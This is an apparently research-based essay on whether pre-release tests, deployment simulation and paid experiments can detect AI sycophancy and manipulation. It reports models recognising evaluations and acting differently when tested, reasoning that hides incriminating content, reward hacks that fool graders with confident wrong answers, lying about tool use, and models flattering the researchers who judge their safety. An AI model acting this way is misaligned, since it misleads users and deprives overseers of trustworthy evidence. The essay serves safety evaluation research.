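| Relationship conversations | 100 | 5,000 |
| Expected failures in them | 5 | 250 |
| Other conversations | 9,900 | 5,000 |
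| Expected failures in them | 5 | 2.5 |
| Failure rate before reweighting | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| Failure rate after reweighting | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A conversation's weight is its topic's share of public use divided by that topic's share of the sample. In the oversampled group, each relationship conversation counts as 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 conversations, and each other conversation as 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98. The 250 failures in relationship conversations then count as 5 and the 2.5 failures in the others as about 5, so the total is again about 10 in 10,000.

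With the oversample, the developer can estimate the failure rate in relationship conversations to within 0.6 points, compared with about 4 points from the random sample. In this example, the developer can also estimate the overall rate as precisely as with the random sample. But the oversample has only half as many conversations on other topics, so the developer is less likely to find rare failures there.

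Reweighting can't make up for absent users. If a partner programme has no relationship conversations, there is nothing to weight. If it has 5 in 10,000, each must count as 20, so a single failure would raise the estimated public failure rate by 0.2 points, twice the true overall rate. The weights must also match public use. If the new model is so good at personal advice that relationship conversations grow to 2 percent of use, the public failure rate will be about 0.15 percent, 50 percent higher than the estimate.

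A more serious problem is that recruits may differ from the people they represent in ways nobody has recorded. A volunteer who discusses a mild disagreement for a study is a poor substitute for someone who has been awake all night and believes their partner is poisoning them. Both conversations would count as relationship advice, so weighting by topic would treat them as interchangeable.

### The ethics of recruiting vulnerable people

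Screening can find a small group without exposing everyone else to the model. If 2 percent of people are especially easy to manipulate and a questionnaire could identify them, a developer that wanted 300 of them would have to question about 15,000 people, but the other 14,700 would never need to use the model. However, the developer would be choosing the 300 because the model is likely to harm them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues cited possible ethical problems, as well as cost, as reasons for not running their experiment on real users.

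The possible harm is easy to underestimate. Suppose that 300 people prone to delusions each have 20 conversations with a model, that it confirms a false belief in 5 percent of the conversations, and that one in ten confirmations leads the person to hold the belief more firmly. The study would then strengthen a false belief 30 times. If reviewers read the conversations as they happened and stopped the study at the fifth confirmation, it would end after about 100 conversations and strengthen a false belief 0.5 times on average. Five confirmations in 100 conversations would put the true rate between about 2 and 11 percent. That is precise enough to justify holding back a release, but not to tell whether the next version is slightly better.

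Consent is hard to arrange. Someone in a manic episode may be unable to weigh the risk, and a person who was well when they enrolled may become ill during the study. Participants will be on their guard if they are told the model might flatter them, but they haven't really agreed to the study if its purpose is hidden. Children are the most difficult case. Claude.ai is for adults, but other companies may offer Claude to minors under extra safeguards, so a study of adult volunteers would leave out some of the model's eventual users.

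People who already confide in an older model are easier to include in a study, because switching them to the new model adds risk only if it is worse for them. A developer could also work with people who have recovered from a crisis and have a clinician available, although they may no longer react as they did when they were ill. These limits are reasons to keep such studies small and closely supervised, but they don't justify broad deployment, which exposes the same vulnerable people without their consent and without a rule to stop after five failures.

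## Can testing before release replace what broad use reveals?

A developer can test a new model for flattery without releasing it to the public. It can write test questions, replay old conversations, or pay volunteers to take part in an experiment. If these methods found the same flaws as public use, the developer would lose little knowledge by restricting access, and it could find the flaws before vulnerable people encountered them. The best current method estimates how often a model will misbehave after release. But it needs records of earlier public use, and in its main trial it poorly predicted emotional reliance, the behaviour closest to manipulation among those it tracked.

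### Questions written in advance

In most tests of sycophancy, testers ask a model a question with a known answer and then apply pressure. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) compares the common techniques. Some testers ask "Are you sure about that?" to see whether the model abandons a correct answer. Others describe the user, for example as a 38-year-old PhD candidate, and check whether the answers shift to suit that person. These tests are easy to run and score, but they don't much resemble a conversation in which someone wants comfort or praise.

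*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) explains why pre-release tests may miss some flattery. People often tell a chatbot about an opinion, an idea or something that happened to them, and the model can flatter them in its first reply. A test that compares answers before and after the user pushes back needs a first answer free of flattery, which these conversations may not provide.

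OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance are more realistic. The GPT-5.1 system card describes them as typically very long conversations, close to a worst case, in which an earlier model has already behaved badly. Such tests can show that a new model is worse than its predecessor. On prompts chosen for their difficulty, the voice model GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 for emotional reliance, down from the older model's 0.88, though it equalled or beat that model in the other five categories. But a developer can't tell from a score on hard cases how often the failure will occur in ordinary use, so it can't estimate how many people a release would affect.

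### Extrapolating from the riskiest questions

A model may pass a test of 1,000 questions and still fail on one of the next 100,000. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer many times and a harmful one occasionally. Jones and colleagues try to predict these rare failures by measuring each test question's elicitation probability, which is the probability that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A question with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost certainly get a safe answer in a single trial, but it is a hundred times as likely to cause a failure as one with a probability of 1 in a million.

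The researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Among the riskiest questions, the logarithm of the share scoring above a given value falls roughly linearly as that value rises. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to estimate how risky the worst question would be in a much larger set.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a test of 1,000 questions, the riskiest 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and the single riskiest has a probability of 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, as the questions become ten times rarer. If that pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 questions will have an exponent of about 2.7, or a probability of 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 will have a probability of about 1 in 60. The developer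 would then expect failures after release, even though it saw none in testing.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, and on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. For the chemical and biological requests, they used between 100 and 1,000 questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they went from 900 questions to 90,000. They were too low in 34 percent of cases, which would falsely reassure a developer. A developer could still use a forecast that may be wrong by a factor of ten to decide whether to investigate, but not to determine whether the next model flatters slightly more than the last.

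The method is also harder to apply to flattery than to dangerous chemistry. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model. Flattery can take many forms, so a developer would have to generate and grade many answers to each question. In a smaller experiment, the researchers did generate at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 questions, but they only had to search the answers for a keyword.

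The forecasts also assume that the test questions and the real ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest using past conversations or a small beta test to ensure this, but they didn't study what happens when the distributions differ. So a forecast based on coding questions from a partner programme would apply only to more coding questions.

### Replaying real conversations

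OpenAI's deployment simulation uses the public's own past conversations as test questions. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of messages that users recently sent to the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
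3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Have another model grade each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, grade a sample of real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

Users never see the simulated replies, so a developer can generate a million of them without flattering anyone. The sample also includes relationship quarrels, health worries and late-night confessions in roughly the same proportions as in real use of the product.

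The researchers tried the simulation method on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools. They compared the method with OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, both methods covered the same category and the real rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases, and the existing tests did so in 7.

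That is a large difference, but it is based on only 13 cases. If the cases were independent, the simulation's true accuracy could be as low as about 64 percent. The comparison covered only categories such as hate, extremism and sexual content, so none of the cases concerned emotional reliance or delusions.

The simulation also forecast the rates themselves, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of category and release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

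This correlation is less impressive than it looks. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so any method that identifies the common ones will score well. In a calculation from the published rates for GPT-5.4, the forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the model's real rates, while the old rates from its predecessor, GPT-5.2, have a correlation of about 0.87 with them.

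### Where the forecasts failed

Williams and colleagues had registered this comparison in advance as the test of their main hypothesis, and the simulation failed it. Over all 20 categories, its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay where it had been with GPT-5.2, which requires no testing. The simulation beat this assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The result for large changes matters more, since a developer who assumes no change will miss all of them. But the developer doesn't know before release which rates will change a lot, so it can't tell which forecasts to trust.

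The forecasts the researchers filed before GPT-5.4's release did not clearly beat OpenAI's existing tests either. After the release, they improved the simulation and filed new forecasts before looking at the outcomes. In their final analysis, the new forecasts were closer to the outcomes than the existing tests were in 6 of 9 categories, a difference just large enough to be statistically significant. The researchers don't count this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the comparison after they saw the results.

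The table shows the categories closest to manipulation and emotional harm, along with the worst forecast and one of the best. The figures are bad replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
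| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had run a search. The simulation underestimated how often this happened by a factor of 21. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated product and the real one, which engineers can reduce. The researchers have since fixed what they think was the main cause, a separate system for generating the replies. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

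Even that would not be good enough for emotional reliance, because the real rate rose by a factor of about 2.5 and an error of that size could hide the entire rise. The actual forecast was lower than GPT-5.2's rate, so a developer who relied on it would have expected a slight improvement. In all three emotional categories, GPT-5.2's rate was a better guide than the simulation.

The 20 categories did not include ordinary sycophancy. A model could praise every bad business plan without affecting any of these figures, unless the search for new misbehaviour detected the flattery. A developer can easily close this gap by adding a grader for flattery and running it on the same replies. Such a grader would very probably have detected the problem with the April 2025 GPT-4o update before it reached any users.

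False alarms matter more for rarer forms of manipulation. A grader that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless replies adds about 10 false cases per 100,000 replies, which is about as high as the entire rate forecast for emotional reliance. Using the same grader before and after release makes the two rates comparable, but both could still be wrong.

### Tests that a model can recognise

A test can also mislead if the model recognises it and behaves differently. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9 to 100 percent of the records from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of real ChatGPT conversations. It mistook nearly all simulated conversations for real use, labelling only 5.1 percent of them as tests.

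These figures show how often the model can recognise an evaluation when asked. It mentioned being evaluated less often while it worked. In tests of alignment, which check for behaviour such as scheming and cheating, it wrote in its private reasoning that it was being evaluated in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of cases, compared with 0.018 percent in real use. OpenAI writes on its alignment blog that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced some alignment tests. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, again lists this awareness among the limits on what the tests show.

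Flattery may be especially hard to measure when a model can recognise tests. Most users like agreement, but someone testing for sycophancy wants candour, and the question often makes that obvious. Training on approval could therefore produce a model that flatters users and is candid with testers. Suppose a model flatters in 10 percent of conversations that look real and 2 percent of those that look like tests. A test it always recognised would give a rate of 2 percent. A replay in which 5 percent of conversations looked like tests would give 9.6 percent, close to the true rate of 10 percent.

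OpenAI's figures may not apply to flattery, for two reasons. First, the ordinary tests in the study covered coding, mathematics, scheming and cheating, often in an exam-like format, so a well-written conversation about a marriage might be harder to recognise as a test. Second, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. A new model has to continue from an older model's replies, and the study did not check whether it would notice the change in style.

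Some of the graders read the model's private reasoning as well as its reply, but that reasoning may become less useful as evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. This matters most for deception, where the grader needs to know what the model was trying to do. It matters less for emotional reliance and delusions, which graders judge without the reasoning, and for flattery, which is usually visible in the reply.

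### What a single reply leaves out

Deployment simulation generates only one reply to each sampled conversation. The conversation may already be long, so the method can show how a new model responds to someone who has been describing a conspiracy for an hour. But the older model wrote all the earlier replies in that conversation.

Replaying an older model's conversations can fail to show that a new model draws people in gradually. For example, users might come to treat the chatbot as a romantic partner in 1 in 1,000 conversations with the older model and 1 in 100 with the new one. Because only 1 in 1,000 of the replayed conversations reaches that point, the simulation would find at most a tenth of the cases that would occur after release, even if the new model encouraged dependence in every one of them.

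In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. Longer simulations may well add little for hateful content or lying about tools, which a grader can identify from one reply. For manipulation, a longer simulation would need a simulated user who became attached or suspicious as a real one would. Even a long replay cannot show whether a person sees less of their friends after two months with the model, because the real person does not take part in it.

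Simulation is also likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI puts the practical limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. Within 90 days, a restricted programme with 100,000 conversations a day could learn from complaints only of failures more common than about 1 in 30,000. Simulation can therefore find rarer failures than a fairly large restricted deployment can, without involving any users, provided a grader can recognise the failure in one reply.

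A developer could find rarer failures by replaying more of the conversations that seem risky and then correcting for their overrepresentation in the sample, which Williams and colleagues propose as future work. It could also generate many replies to each of those conversations and extrapolate from the worst, as Jones and colleagues do. Real conversations come much closer than invented questions to meeting that method's assumption that test inputs are distributed like those in actual use. But neither group tested the two methods together on flattery.

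### How long old conversations stay useful

Simulation lets a developer learn by replaying conversations people have already had with a model. A company that has never had a popular chatbot has no such conversations to replay, and one that keeps each new model restricted must take them from an older model. If that older model remains in public use, the developer still receives new conversations every day. These are out of date only in that people are talking to a weaker model, and may not ask it for things they would ask of the new one.

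The trial with GPT-5.4 gives some idea of how much error comes from forecasting with conversations that are a few months old. The forecast used conversations from 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026, and the researchers measured the real rates between 12 and 26 March. The change in what people talked about accounted for errors of no more than a factor of about 2.5, and less in most categories. But both models served the same people in the same product, and the researchers warn that their results don't show what would happen after a sudden change in what a model can do.

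WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, provides a test over a longer period. Volunteers used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free and agreed to the release of their transcripts without identifying details. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five newer OpenAI models write the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations. They then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in recent ChatGPT use.

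The old WildChat conversations were surprisingly useful for forecasting. Across three GPT-5 models, forecasts based on them were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT data, according to Williams and colleagues. The WildChat forecasts also identified which of two models would do better 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and their correlation with real rates was 0.65. Individual forecasts could be much further off, with 95 percent falling within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

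WildChat is probably less useful for detecting manipulation than these averages suggest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and in 3 percent the user only said hello. Users had agreed to publication, so they may also have withheld their most private problems. Even if the dataset matched current use perfectly, 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2 would include only about 13 that encouraged emotional reliance and three or four that reinforced delusions, too few to detect a moderate change between models.

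On this evidence, conversations a few months old are good enough for rough estimates of common failures in ordinary chat. After two or three years, they still help a developer tell common failures from rare ones, but they don't help the developer decide whether a new model manipulates people slightly more than the last. Neither study measured the period in between. Conversations about personal matters may go out of date sooner than most, because people change how they use chatbots. On Claude, for example, potentially distorting conversations became more common during 2025, even within the same topics.

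A developer can therefore restrict a new model for several months and lose little of this kind of knowledge, as long as it keeps an older one in public use. If it restricts several generations in a row, the conversations it collects may still be recent, but the public model in them will be less and less like the newest one. If it withdraws its last public model, it will stop receiving new conversations.

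A company that restricts access to a model could continue testing it with records from its own staff. OpenAI used about 120,000 internal coding sessions with GPT-5.4 to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company. Letting an untested model act on live systems would have been dangerous, so another model imitated the tools, using the code and past tool responses. When a model tried to pick out the real session, it chose the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time, close to chance. OpenAI later ran a similar simulation of GPT-6 Astra with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. These simulations can show that a model will exceed its permissions, but programmers' work sessions contain little evidence of how it would treat a lonely person.

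### Experiments with paid participants

Replayed conversations show what a model writes, but not whether anyone believes it. Google DeepMind measured belief directly in the nine studies that King summarised. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports the full results. The studies tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people and covered public policy, investments and dietary supplements.

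Each participant first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how strongly they supported a policy. About a third then read cards that argued mostly for one side. The others had at least five exchanges with a model that the researchers had secretly instructed to persuade them. The researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics with half of this group, and not to deceive people or invent information with the other half. Participants then gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus for a trial of a supplement. Afterwards the researchers told them that the funds, supplements and charities were invented.

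The model was most effective on investments, where it changed people's minds and got them to stake money more often than the cards did. It had less effect on public policy and least on health. When it had no instruction to manipulate, it was less effective than the cards at strengthening people's existing preference for a supplement. Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A developer that tests manipulation on American investors therefore can't assume the result applies to Indian patients.

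The researchers also counted eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency, in the conversations about policy. At least one appeared in 30.3 percent of the model's replies when the researchers had told it to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when they had not. Yet the extra manipulation made no significant difference to how many participants changed their minds about policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, and disparaging other groups with more. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for how many they tested, so the results don't establish which tactics work.

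This is a problem for deployment simulation, which can only count what a model writes. If manipulative replies doubled from one model to the next, the harm might double, stay the same or fall. The studies don't provide a clean measure of harm either. They count anyone who moved towards the model's position, including people persuaded by a good argument, and a conversation may hold attention better than a set of cards. Even when the model wasn't instructed to manipulate, it had a hidden goal, which an ordinary chatbot normally does not, so the 8.8 percent is not an estimate of how often Gemini manipulates its users.

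Testing on simulated people would be cheaper but probably less accurate. When Akbulut and colleagues generated artificial conversations about policy, the model used manipulative tactics more often than it had with real participants, whether or not the researchers had told it to.

Experiments with people also detect only common effects. With about 1,100 participants in each condition for each subject, the researchers had a good chance of noticing a difference of about 6 percentage points in an outcome that would otherwise occur half the time. They would not have noticed a model that seriously misled 1 person in 1,000. The conversations were short text exchanges, and none concerned mental health, companionship or romance. King says that Google DeepMind is exploring how to test higher-stakes subjects ethically, including deeply held personal beliefs. Researchers can't justify causing real harm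 for an experiment, so the participants risked only a small bonus, and their choices are weak evidence of how the model would influence someone thinking of stopping their medication.

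## Can a model used only inside a company manipulate the people who matter most?

In Google DeepMind's experiments, a misled participant could lose only a small bonus. If a model misleads a researcher at the company that built it, the researcher may approve a flawed training method or accept a weak safety test, which may harm everyone who uses the company's next model.

Internal access may cover the whole company or only a few teams or executives. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, warns that the most advanced models might only ever be used internally. Anthropic's Model 2 may be an example. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic did not plan to release it, although it appeared more powerful than Mythos. On a test of how well models can substitute for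 Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

If Model 2 flatters people, keeping it internal protects the public but not the staff who choose training methods, judge safety evidence and decide on releases. These staff are high-leverage users, meaning that their decisions affect many others. They normally use a new model before its release already, but restriction can prolong their exposure, and it delays outside complaints that might show them they were wrong.

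### Weighting users by influence

The earlier calculation of harm counted only what happens to the user. A bad decision by a high-leverage user also harms other people, and a rough estimate of this indirect harm is

indirect harm = C × f × a × u × H.

C is the number of conversations in which staff ask the model to help them judge something important, and f is the share in which it gives a flattering or overstated answer. The staff member accepts such an answer with probability a, and colleagues fail to catch the error with probability u. H is the harm the resulting decision does to others.

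Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3,000 employees have a million conversations with an internal model in 90 days, and that 1 in 10,000 of these, or 100 in total, harms the employee directly. Fifty of the employees work on training and release decisions, and each asks the model about safety evidence 20 times. The model overstates the evidence in 2 percent of these 1,000 conversations, one overstatement in ten convinces the person, and colleagues miss one in twenty of the resulting errors. This leads to an average of 0.1 bad decisions. If a bad decision causes 100,000 harmful conversations with the company's next public model, the expected indirect harm is 10,000 harmful conversations, a hundred times the direct harm.

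The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Expected indirect harm (conversations) |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000 |
| The model overstates the evidence half as often | 5,000 |
| Colleagues miss 1 error in 200 | 1,000 |
| Colleagues miss half the errors | 100,000 |
| The company reverses the decision after 1 percent of the harm | 100 |

The answer depends mostly on how well colleagues catch errors and how quickly the company can reverse a bad decision. Nobody seems to have measured either, and a guess at each could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The number of users matters much less. Cutting internal access from 3,000 people to 300 would avoid about 90 percent of the direct harm, but none of the indirect harm if the 50 decision-makers kept their access.

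The average of 10,000 is also a poor guide to what would happen at any one company. In this example, each company has about a 90 percent chance that no bad decision gets through, and about a 10 percent chance of at least 100,000 harmful conversations. Most such companies would see no damage and could conclude that their model was harmless.

The formula also leaves out mistakes that staff would have made without the model. If the model's advice prevents as many bad decisions as it causes, and the decisions are equally important, the net indirect harm is zero. A candid model could therefore make internal use safer than no use.

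### How a model can flatter a researcher

Sycophancy towards staff can be ordinary, such as when a model calls a researcher's weak idea promising. This may waste several weeks, but an experiment will usually expose the mistake.

An overstated result can go uncorrected for longer. Suppose a researcher asks the model whether a two-point improvement on a test shows that a safety fix worked, and the model says yes, although chance could easily explain a difference of that size. The researcher was hoping for this answer and has little reason to question it. Colleagues may read only the summary, which presents the improvement as an established finding.

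The most harmful mistake is probably to confirm that a model is safe when the evidence is weak. Staff who believe the answer may cancel further tests that would have shown it was wrong.

The same training on human approval that makes a model flatter the public can cause all of this, and training with automated graders may add to it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes a check of the software that monitors Mythos Preview's training for reward hacks, which are ways of earning a high score without doing the task properly. The software detected about 90 percent of the hacks often enough to treat them as severe. The hacks it did not reliably detect included one in which the model states a wrong answer so confidently that a grader accepts it. A model rewarded for this could learn to sound confident, and a busy researcher might be no harder to convince than the grader.

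Deliberate manipulation by a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend) is a separate danger. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which models acted covertly to influence later outcomes.

Ordinary flattery doesn't always favour release. A researcher who fears a model is dangerous and asks leading questions about it may get agreement too. But staff at a company with a launch date probably hope for good news more often than bad.

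Research on sycophancy has spread to several professional uses, and *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) cites 2026 benchmarks for financial software, medical images and audio. There seems to be no published study of sycophancy towards AI researchers or government officials. More broadly, *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* points out that sycophancy research does not evaluate how people perceive the model's behaviour. A test of the model's answers therefore covers only f in the formula above, and shows little about whether staff would accept them.

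A company could measure f cheaply and without any public users. It could ask the model to assess real research results twice each, once as the user's own work and once as the work of a colleague whom the user doubts. If the model called 60 percent of results convincing in the first version and 50 percent in the second, about 400 results would give the company an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

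### Consultants who questioned GPT-4

Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study that casts doubt on whether experts who question a model's answers will catch its mistakes, as companies usually assume. Researchers from MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick asked 72 Boston Consulting Group employees to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment, with help from GPT-4. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts, about 60 per person, and classified the persuasive tactics in the model's replies.

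When consultants questioned an answer, GPT-4 first produced more statistics to support its original conclusion, which was sometimes wrong. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept the conclusion. After further questions, it used a wider mix of tactics, making claims about its credibility, restating its logic and building rapport with the user, and its replies came to resemble a sales pitch.

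GPT-4 flattered the consultants without giving way, which is partly the opposite of sycophancy. Claude's characteristic failure in personal guidance was to give way under pressure. The practical result may be similar for someone judging evidence, because questioning either model is an unreliable way to find out whether it is right.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may respond quite differently to a challenge, so the study is now mainly of historical interest. Walsh also doesn't say how many consultants accepted a wrong recommendation. The number of persuasive tactics doesn't show how much harm they did, because a good analyst who had been right the first time would also cite more figures when challenged.

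The researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat and have separate models criticise the answers. AI researchers can often do better by repeating the experiment. But they can't do this for questions that are mostly a matter of judgment, such as whether a set of safety tests covers the most important dangers.

### AI against expert persuaders

There is much better evidence on how persuasive newer models are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments in which people or models tried to persuade 6,923 participants in 18,978 conversations. The experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026, and the models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

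In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or a model. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the models moved it.

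| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | Models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the model and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching narrowed the gap between the debaters and the models in the same round of the experiment only from 6.0 to 4.1 points.

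The gap disappeared when the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Normally the models' replies averaged almost 300 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. These limits cut the models' checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the shift in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants suspected their partner of making things up almost as often when the claims were true as when they were false.

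A fourth experiment tested whether persuasion changed what people did. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased donations by 21.3 pence per person over the control group, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased them by 6.6 pence.

The effects faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 people from the first three experiments for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. In this group, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The experiment on donations had no detectable lasting effect.

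These results are limited evidence about AI companies, because the experts did the persuading and the people whose minds changed were online survey participants discussing subjects outside their work. The models' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. That is some evidence that knowledge protects people, but a well-informed survey participant is very different from a researcher who has worked on the same problem for years.

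The researchers had also instructed the models to persuade, while an internal assistant isn't normally told to argue for a position. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that although the models were more persuasive than strangers, they may not be more persuasive than someone a person already knows and trusts. An employee can ask someone like that before acting on a model's answer.

Other differences could increase the risk. Staff may talk to a model every day for months, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations renew its persuasive effect. The fading of that effect would also provide little protection if a manager talked to the model and approved a release the same afternoon.

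The finding about the number of claims probably matters most for research work. If a conversation about an experiment contains 37 claims and three are wrong, a researcher who checks five at random has a 36 percent chance of picking at least one wrong claim. Asking the model for a shorter answer, with just the few claims the conclusion depends on, would make checking easier.

### What Anthropic's risk reports cover

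In its April update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered whether a model with wide access inside an organisation could tamper with its systems or manipulate its decisions in ways that make serious harm from AI more likely. It concluded that this risk was very low, but higher than for earlier models. The evidence included tests of the model's behaviour, monitoring of its training and its record in early internal use.

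The update covers flattery in less detail. Its scope is actions that are contrary to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, or that are otherwise obviously undesirable. It excludes "honest mistakes", so it might or might not cover a model that overrates a result because the researcher hopes it is true. Anthropic names sycophancy as one of the behaviours that training could accidentally reinforce, but none of the six specific dangers it analyses is ordinary flattery of staff.

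Some of Anthropic's safeguards against deliberate sabotage would nevertheless work against flattery. Anthropic writes that staff don't rely on Claude without human review for any critical part of research and development, and that researchers pay close attention to the quality of Claude's work. It expects this protection to weaken as models become more reliable. It also expects monitoring to be less effective when a model suggests hypotheses or interprets results, two tasks in which a flattering answer is easy to mistake for a sound one.

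The update also describes staff using a model to help judge the safety of its own training. An early version of Mythos Preview rated the training environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises) for signs that they might encourage it to seek power. None scored above 18 out of 100. Staff reviewed every environment that scored above 5, along with the few for which the rating had failed, and found nothing concerning. But this review would have missed a dangerous environment that the model had wrongly scored at 3. Anthropic says the ratings agreed with what staff already knew about the environments, which is reassuring, though someone checking for flattery would also want people to read a random sample of the low-scoring ones.

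In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, Axios reported. thezvi notes that the August report again leaves out honest mistakes. In a review that Anthropic included with the report, Claude raised the concern that training might have tuned the models to their alignment tests. A Claude model therefore did more than reassure its developer in at least one case, but criticism in a review that Anthropic requested is weak evidence about everyday conversations.

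Staff opinion can also affect how a company classifies a model's risks. According to SmarterX, an AI education firm, Anthropic's decision that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of one danger threshold ultimately depended on a survey of 16 employees. None thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The same employees said it had raised their productivity by 152 percent on average. Even if they had been a random sample, their unanimous answer would be compatible with about 17 percent of staff disagreeing.

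Nothing suggests that flattery influenced the survey. If Opus 4.6 had led its users to overrate its abilities, they would have been more likely to say it had crossed the threshold, which would have called for more caution. Flattery that led users to overrate a model's honesty or safety would have resulted in less caution.

Government officials are also influential users. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists sabotage of decisions within major governments as a risk. The April update doesn't cover outside use, because Mythos Preview had so few outside users. Other restricted models, such as Gemini 4 Argon, have gone to governments first. An official who asks whether a draft policy is sound can get the same flattery as a researcher, but usually can't check the answer by repeating an experiment.

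### Detecting flattery among staff

A company can learn more from an employee's conversation than from a stranger's because it can interview the employee, read the logs and find out months later whether a research idea from the conversation worked. Staff also know the subject and can notice flattery, as some OpenAI staff did before the April 2025 GPT-4o update. If a model overstates the evidence in 2 percent of conversations about safety, a reviewer who checks 150 of them against the original data has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one example. For coding work, the company can also replay internal sessions with an unreleased model, as OpenAI did.

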